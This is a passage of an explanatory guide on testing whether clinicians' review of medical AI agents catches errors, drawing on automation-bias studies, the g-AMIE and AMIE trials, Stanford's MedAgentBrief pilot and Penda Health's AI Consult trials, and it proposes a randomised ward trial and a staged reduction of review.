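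The test should also use the screen reviewers will have on the ward. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases and randomly assigned them to different formats of GPT-4's output or to no AI. When the model listed five possible diagnoses and its first choice was wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis as their own 63% to 80% of the time. The figure was 25% to 31% when the model gave a single wrong diagnosis, and 30% when it gave step-by-step reasoning. The model was wrong on only four to seven of the cases, depending on the format, so these percentages are imprecise, but a catch rate measured on one screen may not hold for another.

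### Errors of omission

Some planted errors should be things the agent failed to mention. Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham tested both missed findings and false alarms in a pilot study with ten mammogram readers, described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers worked first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system that marked suspicious areas. The test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women whom it wrongly flagged.

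When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less intensively with AI, with 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. When the AI raised a false alarm, the readers did better with it, clearing a median of 39% of the healthy women instead of 21%. They could examine and dismiss a mark on the screen, but they had no mark to dispute when the AI missed a cancer.

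When a medication agent finds no problem with a dangerous drug, it produces no proposal for the pharmacist to review. The ward should include such cases in the test and report their catch rate separately, since an overall average could hide how it differs from the rate for wrong proposals.

### Working out the result

Suppose five pharmacists each review 60 stored proposals, of which 48 are right and 12 are wrong. The results below are invented.

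| | Reviewed | Changed for better or worse | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 60 | 27 put right | c = 45% |
| Right proposals | 240 | 6 made wrong | f = 2.5% |

Within the test, review looks excellent, because it raises the share of right proposals from 80% to 87%. But the ward chose the 80% itself when it planted the errors. If the agent was right 95% of the time in the silent trial, the formula gives

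0.95 × 0.975 + 0.05 × 0.45 = 94.9%.

On the ward, then, the same reviewers would leave accuracy roughly unchanged. They might still be worth having if they catch the dangerous errors, so someone should check which 27 they caught.

The estimates are also rough, with a 95% interval of about 33% to 58% for the catch rate and about 1% to 5% for the false override rate. These ranges are too narrow if the pharmacists differ a lot. The false override rate usually limits what the test can establish. For an agent that is right 98% of the time and a catch rate of 40%, the break-even false override rate is 0.8%. Even if the pharmacists wrongly overrode none of the agent's right proposals, they would have to review about 370 of them before the ward could be reasonably confident that their rate was below 0.8%.

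### Messages and diagnoses

Published experiments often report only one of the two rates. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One misspelled a drug's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

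The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 physicians reviewing AI drafts caught, on average, about a third of the four that contained errors. Only one physician corrected all four. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only five noticed the one involving a sick child. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% thought its drafts were safe to use.

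Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited each flawed draft but left the error in. A hospital that counted edits as evidence of review would have counted these drafts as reviewed even though the errors remained. Neither account reports how often physicians introduced a mistake into the 14 sound drafts, so readers can't tell from them whether review improved the messages overall.

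Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult conventional resources and ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

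| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the difference in reasoning was 14.0 points (95% interval from 8.3 to 19.7). The averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of the errors, which appeared in only three. If the second group did as well as the first on its three cases without errors, it chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors (2 × 76.1 − 90.5).

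That 62% is a generous estimate of the catch rate. Consulting ChatGPT was voluntary, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of physicians in each group did so. Some of the correct diagnoses in cases with flawed advice therefore probably came from physicians who never saw the error. The false override rate is harder to estimate. Physicians who could consult error-free advice still got 9.5% of diagnoses wrong, but these figures don't show how many had read the right answer and rejected it.

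Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Another 72 AI-trained physicians each diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating of the recommendation. The rating was an average across three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval from 1.4 to 13.9).

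The result is promising for directing reviewers' attention on wards. But the researchers inserted the errors themselves, and other models may detect such errors more easily than a mistake that all of them tend to make. The light could well be green for a shared mistake. The trial also tested the two cues together, so it can't show which one helped.

### Whether experience helps

Hospitals may assume that a senior reviewer will catch what a junior one misses, and *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provided early experimental evidence that this is partly true. In the study, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

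In the table, the radiologists count as reviewers of the AI. The false override rate is the share of ratings that were wrong even though the AI's suggestion was right. The last column gives the result of the accuracy formula with a = 0.70.

| Radiologists' experience | Catch rate | False override rate | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19.8% | 20.3% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 24.8% | 18.7% | 64% |
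| Very experienced | 45.5% | 17.7% | 71% |

The most experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the least experienced, but they still missed more than half. They were the only group to do better than the suggestions alone, which were right 70% of the time, and the difference was barely a percentage point. The high false override rates are probably partly due to the scale, since choosing between neighbouring BI-RADS categories involves judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

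A much smaller study found a clearer benefit from experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. These results cover only false alarms, and AuntMinnie's account suggests that missed findings are the greater danger.

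Experience did not help in a larger endoscopy trial. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analysed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, with and without AI. Both rates can be calculated from their counts of 1,034 decisions.

| | 18 non-experts | 4 experts |
|---|---|---|
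| Right without AI | 68% | 71% |
| AI's own accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| Catch rate | 37% | 33% |
| False override rate | 19% | 19% |
| Right with AI | 75% | 74% |

Without the AI, the experts did slightly better than the other group, but with it they no longer had a lead. Both groups improved with the AI's help but still scored about ten points below the AI alone. Across both groups, the break-even false override rate was 6.25%, and the actual rate was three times as high.

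These endoscopists were making their own diagnoses with an AI's help, not checking a finished proposal. In 165 cases, they were wrong and the AI was right. In 154 of those, they had made the same kind of error without the AI and did not change their minds. In the other 11, they abandoned a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. A pharmacist who starts from the agent's proposal has no earlier diagnosis to defend, so her false override rate might be much lower.

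The counts also show that the AI does not cause every miss. The endoscopists finished with a wrong diagnosis in 99 cases where the AI was also wrong, but they had been wrong without the AI in 79 of those cases, so automation bias can explain at most the other 20. To measure how much the agent misleads its reviewers, a hospital needs some of them to judge the same cases without seeing its output.

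Seniority may make people more resistant to both good and bad advice. In the ear study, professors rejected the AI's answer in 34% of disagreements, compared with 16% for senior residents and 20% for junior residents. Only 42% of the professors' rejections ended in a correct diagnosis. This is a reason to choose reviewers by their measured rates of catching wrong outputs, with enough cases per person, rather than by title. A ward that chooses by title could pass over an excellent junior pharmacist for someone who is worse at the work.

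### Whether reviewers learn from results

Few physicians in the heart-sound experiment noticed the AI failing, possibly because they never saw how their patients fared. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave physicians this feedback after every patient, and their results suggest that feedback alone may not be enough for physicians to notice when an AI is failing.

Two online experiments included 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because both groups responded identically. At the end, the physician rated the drug's effectiveness in each group from 0 to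 100. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
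| Rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the drug worked, but the labels led physicians to treat, on average, about ten fewer of the 30 patients with the unfavourable label than of the 30 with the favourable one. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries. Physicians rated the drug's effectiveness nearly correctly for patients with the unfavourable label but overestimated it for those with the favourable one.

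In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, yet the physicians rated it as moderately effective even for patients with the unfavourable label. They had the evidence to see otherwise, because a typical physician treated 11 of the 30 patients with that label and left 19 untreated, and about 70% of each group recovered.

Vinas and colleagues think physicians concluded that the drug worked because they believed the label, gave the drug mostly where they expected it to work, and then saw many treated patients recover. People easily conclude that treatment caused recovery when both are common. In the second experiment, physicians who treated more patients tended to rate the drug higher, though the correlation doesn't show which came first.

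The experiments did not measure a catch rate, because nobody asked the physicians to accept or correct individual labels. They also had no comparison group that saw either no labels or labels from another source. Two earlier experiments by Vinas's group found the same pattern in members of the public. Those experiments did not present the labels as an AI's work, so the effect may come from labels in general.

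One could also defend the physicians, who knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and were following the only guidance they had, as doctors are trained to do with established protocols. Vinas and colleagues accept that trusting the labels may have been reasonable at first, but argue that the final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries. Their argument is persuasive, particularly for the second experiment.

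Feedback about a single patient is also weak evidence when 70% recover and 30% do not. The medication agent's results on a ward will usually be just as hard to interpret, so the hospital should analyse them and tell reviewers what it finds, for example that the agent keeps missing scanned letters, instead of expecting each pharmacist to notice the pattern.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

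Wrong outputs made up 22% of the drafts in Biro and colleagues' study and 30% of the main set in Dratsch and colleagues'. In the first ChatGPT trial, physicians in the flawed-advice group received wrong advice in half of their cases. An agent that has passed a silent trial might be wrong only 2% or 5% of the time. Biro and colleagues suspected that their physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were correct. If so, reviewers who see one error a week would catch an even smaller share of errors than those physicians, who saw four in 18 messages.

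Some evidence from breast screening suggests that people flag cases more readily when problems are common. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, radiologists read a set of mammograms with many more cancers than usual. Without AI, they flagged more of the cancers than the original screening readers had, but also more healthy women. If people reviewing an agent's outputs react to frequent errors in the same way, a test with planted errors will overstate both the catch rate and the false override rate.

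Other differences could push the catch rate the opposite way. Nobody comes to harm in these experiments, so participants may take less care than they would with a real patient. They also can't call the cardiologist or ask the patient what happened last time. A session of an hour or two also gives little evidence of how well a reviewer will check the fortieth proposal of a shift, or how attentive they will be after six months with an agent that is nearly always right.

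A ward can make the test more realistic by planting errors at the rate it expects in practice, but the test then takes longer. If that rate is 5%, the pharmacists would have to review 1,200 proposals, four times as many as in the example above, to see 60 wrong ones.

Once staff use the agent in live care, the ward can also check its estimates without planting errors. Blinded experts judge all the overrides and a random sample of the outputs that reviewers accepted. Suppose reviewers override 60 of 1,000 proposals, and the experts decide that 25 of those overrides corrected an error. The experts also find five errors in a sample of 200 of the 940 accepted proposals, which suggests that reviewers missed about 24 errors among all 940. The catch rate would be 25 out of 49, or about 51%. Because the estimate depends on only five missed errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 32%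 to 71%. The estimate also relies on the experts recognising errors that the reviewers overlooked. These errors occur in real patients' care, so the experts have to report each one as soon as they find it, while there may still be time to change the patient's treatment.

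## Finding out whether reviewed decisions are better

A catch rate measures how well the reviewer spots errors. A hospital also needs to know whether patients get better decisions, and that depends on what the reviewed decisions are compared with. In an invented example, experts judge the geriatric ward's drug decisions and find 80% acceptable when the pharmacist works alone, 90% when the medication agent works alone, and 86% when the pharmacist reviews the agent. The ward's manager could correctly report that decisions were 6 percentage points better than the pharmacist's alone, while a sceptic could correctly report that they were 4 points worse than the agent's alone.

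Studies can compare a reviewed agent with three alternatives:

- The unreviewed agent. Only this comparison isolates what review adds or takes away.
- The clinician alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy the agent needs this comparison, but any gain may come entirely from the agent.
- The better of the two working alone. This tests whether combining them is worthwhile. On the ward the agent is better alone, so the combination falls 4 points short.

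Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone showed how much the choice of comparison matters in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so they are a poor guide to current agents.

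Researchers have less evidence to pool on medical agents. *Artificial intelligence agents in healthcare research* (2026), a scoping review, found that studies had mostly tested these agents in simulations or laboratories and had rarely measured clinical outcomes or safety.

### How g-AMIE divides the work

g-AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients by text, is one of the few for which researchers have rated the same work before and after a physician's review. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe three agents and a physician who work in sequence:

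1. A dialogue agent takes the history. It starts with broad questions, moves to questions that separate the likely diagnoses, and ends with a summary that the patient can correct.
2. A guardrail agent checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains individual medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient.
3. A third agent writes a note for the physician and drafts a message to the patient with the likely diagnosis and next steps.
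4. The physician reads both when she has time, edits them, and either authorises the message or asks to see the patient.

In one test conversation, a patient asked whether her stomach pain could be cancer. The system replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case.

Vedadi and colleagues designed the review screen after interviewing ten physicians and asking them to sketch what they would need. The screen shows the patient's main complaint at the top and the full conversation on the left. The note is in the middle, divided into the four parts physicians commonly use: what the patient reports, measurements, assessment and plan. The draft message is on the right, above the options to send it or arrange a consultation. The physician can edit every part of the note and the draft message.

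Physicians who used the screen liked the familiar format but wanted more than two choices. They suggested adding options to call the patient back, order a test, or send the patient straight to emergency care.

### What the physicians' edits changed

In a test of the arrangement, patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (both often work under a physician's supervision). Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians rated the results.

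| | g-AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual medical advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| Listed warning signs covered | 64.2% | 40.0% | 51.7% |
| Messages the reviewer agreed to send, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Cases with favourable ratings for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |
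| Cases in which edits improved diagnostic quality | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |

g-AMIE's lead over the clinicians is not evidence that review works, because physicians reviewed all three groups. It is also weak evidence that g-AMIE interviews patients better than clinicians do in practice. Physicians learn to link their questions to a diagnosis they can discuss, and these physicians had no training in holding it back. Vedadi and colleagues, all Alphabet employees, warn against reading the results as a measure of clinicians' ability.

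Only the comparison of g-AMIE's notes before and after the edits tests the effect of review. Edits improved the rated quality of the diagnoses in four of the 60 cases, lowered it in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur about one time in twenty. Vedadi and colleagues conclude that oversight "does not reliably improve composite performance". They suggest that regression towards the mean may explain part of the pattern, since notes that start with high ratings have more room to fall.

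Edits to the plan generally made g-AMIE's choice of tests and examinations worse but improved its recommendations for follow-up. Raters thought the physician had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of g-AMIE's cases.

The reviewing physicians, however, thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all groups, needed a clinically significant change. They may have been responding to things the ratings didn't measure. In one case, the patient had vomited what looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE recommended an urgent examination with a camera, and the physician added that the patient should go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned. That warning could save her life without making the list of diagnoses more accurate.

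Other edits may have removed useful content. g-AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians' notes, and physicians often shortened them, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues point out that some physicians were writing for the patient, some for colleagues and some for billing, while the raters may have had another reader in mind. This is a fair defence of changes in style, but it is less convincing for the diagnoses, because each scenario had a known answer.

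The average rating also doesn't show rare, serious corrections. In one case, g-AMIE left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues read through the edits and found that physicians consistently corrected invented or misremembered details. A hospital could reasonably keep review because of such corrections, even if the average rating did not rise, provided it also counted the harm from bad edits.

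Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a whole text consultation in an earlier study. The saving is plausible, but the estimate comes from comparing two separate studies and leaves out any later consultation the reviewer requests. Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. Physicians described the editing as mentally demanding.

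### From actors to real patients

Google has since tried a related version of the system with real patients, under a different form of oversight. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care practice in Boston. Each chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment. AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses with the patient, while a physician watched live and could stop the conversation. The clinician who later saw the patient received the conversation and a summary that included AMIE's list of diagnoses.

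The supervisors never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The supervisors also spoke to each patient straight afterwards and corrected any errors they had noticed, so the study can't show what would have happened if patients had gone home with only AMIE's account. The study also excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and people whose primary language was not English.

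Eight weeks later, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included it in 90% of cases, and its top three had included it in 75%. Blinded evaluators found no significant difference between AMIE and the clinicians in the quality of the diagnoses, or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

The clinicians could read AMIE's diagnoses before the appointment, so they were not working alone. The diagnosis results are therefore closer to a comparison of an unreviewed agent with clinicians who had read its output and then seen the patient. This does not apply to the results for plans, because the researchers hid AMIE's plans from the clinicians. No clinicians worked without AMIE, so the study does not show whether reading its output improved their decisions.

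### Hospital summaries at Stanford

Stanford has tested an agent, MedAgentBrief, in routine hospital work. It drafts the summary that a physician writes for whoever takes over a patient's care after a hospital stay, and physicians could edit or ignore its drafts. Stanford University (2026) reports that writing a summary takes 15 to 30 minutes per patient. MedAgentBrief starts with the admission note and the latest progress note. According to *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, it then goes through the remaining notes in order, adding important information and tagging each new statement with its source. Finally, it checks for unsupported claims.

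Eleven physicians on one Stanford unit received drafts by email every night for ten weeks in 2025. The agent wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of them (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 drafts. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports what they found in the unedited text:

| Physicians' feedback | Share of 100 drafts |
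|---|---|
| Something missing | 25% |
| Something inaccurate | 20% |
| Something invented | 2% |
| No potential for harm | 88% |

One physician thought a draft could cause moderate harm, but two independent investigators judged it posed no risk. The missing material included plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about a diagnosis. According to the study, physicians could identify such gaps during review.

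The feedback supports a narrower claim because it covers only the gaps that physicians noticed and comes mostly from drafts they chose to use. They rated 88 of the 219 drafts they used, but only 12 from the 165 discharges in which they did not use the agent's text. If they rejected the worst drafts, the sample makes the agent look safer than it was.

The researchers did not compare the edited summaries with the unedited drafts or with summaries physicians wrote alone. The 57% therefore measures how often physicians found a draft useful enough to include, not whether their changes improved the draft.

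The pilot compared physicians' work before and after they had the agent. Over 65% thought it saved time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes and was not statistically significant. Average work exhaustion fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, although burnout scores rose for two of the ten physicians who answered the survey. Without a control group, the researchers could not separate the agent's effect from other changes on the unit. But the gap between perceived and measured savings is a good reason for a hospital to measure time with its computer logs as well as a survey.

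Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, found that a language model's draft summaries needed less editing than physicians' drafts to approach a quality standard. The resulting summaries were at least as complete, concise and cohesive as those from physicians' drafts, but they contained more invented details. As in the g-AMIE trial, this shows which draft is a better starting point for an editor, but not how much the editor contributes.

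### An AI check in Kenyan clinics

At Penda Health, the Kenyan network that introduced AI Consult in stages, the roles are reversed, with the clinician making the decision and the AI checking it for mistakes. Whenever the clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record to a language model. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician may open. A red warning appears on the screen, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing.

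Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and was uncomfortable changing it. An earlier version, which clinicians had to start with a button, covered only about 60% of visits. A ward that lets people contest an agent's outputs faces the same timing problem, since a challenge is easier to act on before anyone has told the patient the plan.

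*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* describes the first large evaluation, which covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians rated the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. This amounts to about one fewer diagnostic error per 18 visits and one fewer treatment error per 14. When staff telephoned patients afterwards, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Employees of Penda, Nairobi County and OpenAI wrote the paper, and the tool uses an OpenAI model.

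A randomised trial then made patients' health the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Neither the patients nor the physicians who judged the failures knew which group a patient was in.

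Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, probably because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. At one clinic, 585 of 675 patients saw a clinician without the AI tool, while at another, 1,088 of 1,489 saw a clinician with it. If failures were more common at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw totals would hide a benefit. A trial that balanced the groups within each clinic would depend less on the adjustment.

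The trial was also too small to detect modest effects. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large improvement to expect from a tool for general primary care, where most people recover anyway. The estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. Later calculations suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

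Experts did rate the clinicians' work more highly in the AI group. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were 74% higher for the diagnosis and 71% higher for the treatment plan. The University of Birmingham reported this finding under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. But the experts judged written records, and clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into them, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The same caution applies to the error ratings in the earlier study.

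The trial also provides some evidence on how people respond to good advice. The experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases. Much sound advice seems to have gone unused, though clinicians may have known things that the record left out. No patients received the AI's advice without a clinician's decision, so the trial can't show how much those decisions affected patients' health.

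### What each study compared

The table shows which comparisons each study supports. It includes Everett and colleagues' trial of review order, in which physicians scored higher with AI than with conventional resources, but no higher than the AI did alone.

| Study | Reviewed agent against unreviewed agent | Against clinician alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vedadi and colleagues (g-AMIE) | Yes, before and after edits | Time only, using an earlier study | No |
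| Brodeur and colleagues (AMIE) | Partly, for diagnoses | No | No |
| Stanford pilot | No | Time and burnout only, without a control group | No |
| Small and colleagues | No | No, because both kinds of draft needed editing | No |
| *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* | No | Yes | No |
| Agweyu and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| Everett and colleagues | Yes, in written cases | Yes, in written cases | Yes, in written cases |

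The studies that isolate the effect of review used actors or written cases, while the large studies in real clinics tested whether the AI helps a clinician. None of them measured whether patients did better because someone had reviewed an agent's output.

### A trial for the geriatric ward

A hospital can make all three comparisons in one trial if the agent runs all the time but staff see its proposals only some of the time. Suppose six wards take part for 48 weeks, divided into four-week periods. At the start of each period, the hospital randomly picks three wards whose staff will see and review the proposals. On the other three, the agent still runs, but staff don't see its proposals and make drug decisions as they did before. The hospital stores every proposal before anyone reads it.

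The unit of randomisation is one ward for one period. Assigning individual patients would be simpler, but a pharmacist who had just seen the agent flag a drug for one patient would probably look for that drug in the next patient. Assigning pharmacists would leave nurses and physicians working with both arrangements at once. Assigning each ward to one arrangement for the whole trial would put only three wards in each arm, so one unusual ward could determine the result.

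Alternating can also make the agent's benefit look smaller than it is, because staff may remember what the agent taught them after its proposals disappear. Penda's clinicians seem to have learned in this way, since the share of visits that started with a red output fell from 45% to 35% during the first study. Such learning is good for patients, and the ward can reduce its effect on the trial, though not remove it, by leaving the first week after each switch out of the analysis.

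Experts who do not know where a decision came from then judge whether it was acceptable:

| Question | Decisions to compare |
|---|---|
| Does review improve the agent's proposals? | The stored proposal and the final decision for the same patient, in periods when staff see the agent |
| Does the agent with its reviewer improve on usual care? | Final decisions in periods with and without visible proposals |
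| Is the combination better than either alone? | Final decisions with the agent, against the agent's hidden proposals or the staff's own decisions, whichever are better |

Testing whether review improves decisions takes the fewest expert judgements, because experts need to compare only the proposals that reviewers changed. Suppose reviewers change 60 of 1,000 proposals. The experts prefer the new decision in 30 cases and the agent's proposal in 12, and see no difference in 18. Review has improved a net 18 decisions per 1,000. McNemar's test, used as in the silent trial, gives a statistic of 7.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The experts should also rate how much harm each wrong decision could have done.

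The raters should judge the drug, the dose and the planned checks, presented in a standard format, not the wording of the notes. Otherwise the trial could repeat the problem at Penda, where a better-written record may have earned a better rating for the same care. The raters also need to see whatever the reviewer learned before deciding. If the pharmacist telephoned the cardiologist, a rater who doesn't know about the call may think the pharmacist overrode the agent on a hunch.

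The hospital would prefer to measure patients' health, but a trial that did so would need discouragingly many patients. The table shows how many it would need for an 80% chance of detecting each difference between usual care and the reviewed agent. The figures include an extra 50%, as in the Penda trial, to allow for similarities between patients on the same ward.

| Outcome | Usual care | Reviewed agent | Patients needed |
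|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable decision | 85% | 90% | About 2,000 |
| Harm from a drug within 30 days | 10% | 7% | About 4,100 |
| Harm from a drug within 30 days | 5% | 4% | About 20,000 |

If about 30 patients on each ward receive a proposal in each period, the trial includes about 2,160 patients, or somewhat fewer if the weeks after each switch are excluded. For a trial of this size, the realistic primary outcome is whether decisions are acceptable. The hospital should still record falls, readmissions, deaths and harm from drugs, so that it can stop the trial early if something goes wrong and other hospitals can pool the results with their own.

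No unreviewed proposal reaches a patient in this design, so it measures how review affects decisions but does not directly measure its effect on health. A trial that let some proposals take effect without review would be defensible only where a mistake would do little harm, such as with a proposal to move a vitamin tablet to the morning.

The trial could also test the contest procedure. In half of the periods with visible proposals, staff would accept, edit or reject them on a plain screen. In the other half, they would use the full procedure, with stated grounds, deadlines and an adjudicator. The difference between the two forms of review is likely to be smaller than the difference between having the agent and not having it, so this version needs more wards or a longer trial. The hospital should record staff hours for both, because a procedure that improves a few more decisions may still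 take time that the pharmacist would have spent with patients.

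## Deciding when to review fewer outputs

A trial may show that review improves decisions, but review also takes staff time. At two minutes each, 1,000 proposals take a pharmacist about 33 hours, most of a working week. A hospital whose agent has a good local record will want to reduce that time. In a staged release, the hospital writes down in advance how far it may reduce review as the record grows, and what would require a return to full review.

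### Three stages and the conditions between them

The plan below is for the ward's medication agent. The figures are invented, and another hospital could set stricter ones.

| Stage | What staff review before it takes effect | Conditions for entering the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Every output | All proposals | The agent has passed its silent trial |
| Sample plus high-risk cases | All high-risk proposals and a random 10% of the rest | Blinded experts have found at most two serious errors in 1,000 low-risk proposals, spread over three months |
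| Exceptions only | Contested proposals, and those that the software flags | At most two serious errors in a further 3,000 low-risk proposals, and no patient group for whom the agent does clearly worse |

A proposal can be high-risk because of the drug (a blood thinner), the action (stopping a drug rather than moving it to the evening) or the patient (someone with documents the agent could not read). The proposal to stop the beta-blocker would be high-risk for at least two of these reasons, so it would stay under full review no matter how well the agent performed on average.

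If the random sample covers 85 low-risk proposals a week, the ward needs about eight months to collect the 3,000 required for the last stage. Even then, experts should continue after-the-fact checks of a few dozen random outputs each month, because otherwise the ward would learn about errors only when someone happened to notice one.

Restoring full review should be easier than reducing it. A committee might have to approve a reduction, while the lead pharmacist can restore full review on her own the same day. The plan can require her to do so after a serious error reaches a patient, after an unusual run of errors in the sample, or when the hospital changes its record system. Restoring full review also takes staff. If the hospital has given the pharmacist's hours to another ward, it cannot go back to checking 1,000 proposals a week, and its only safe option is to switch the agent off.

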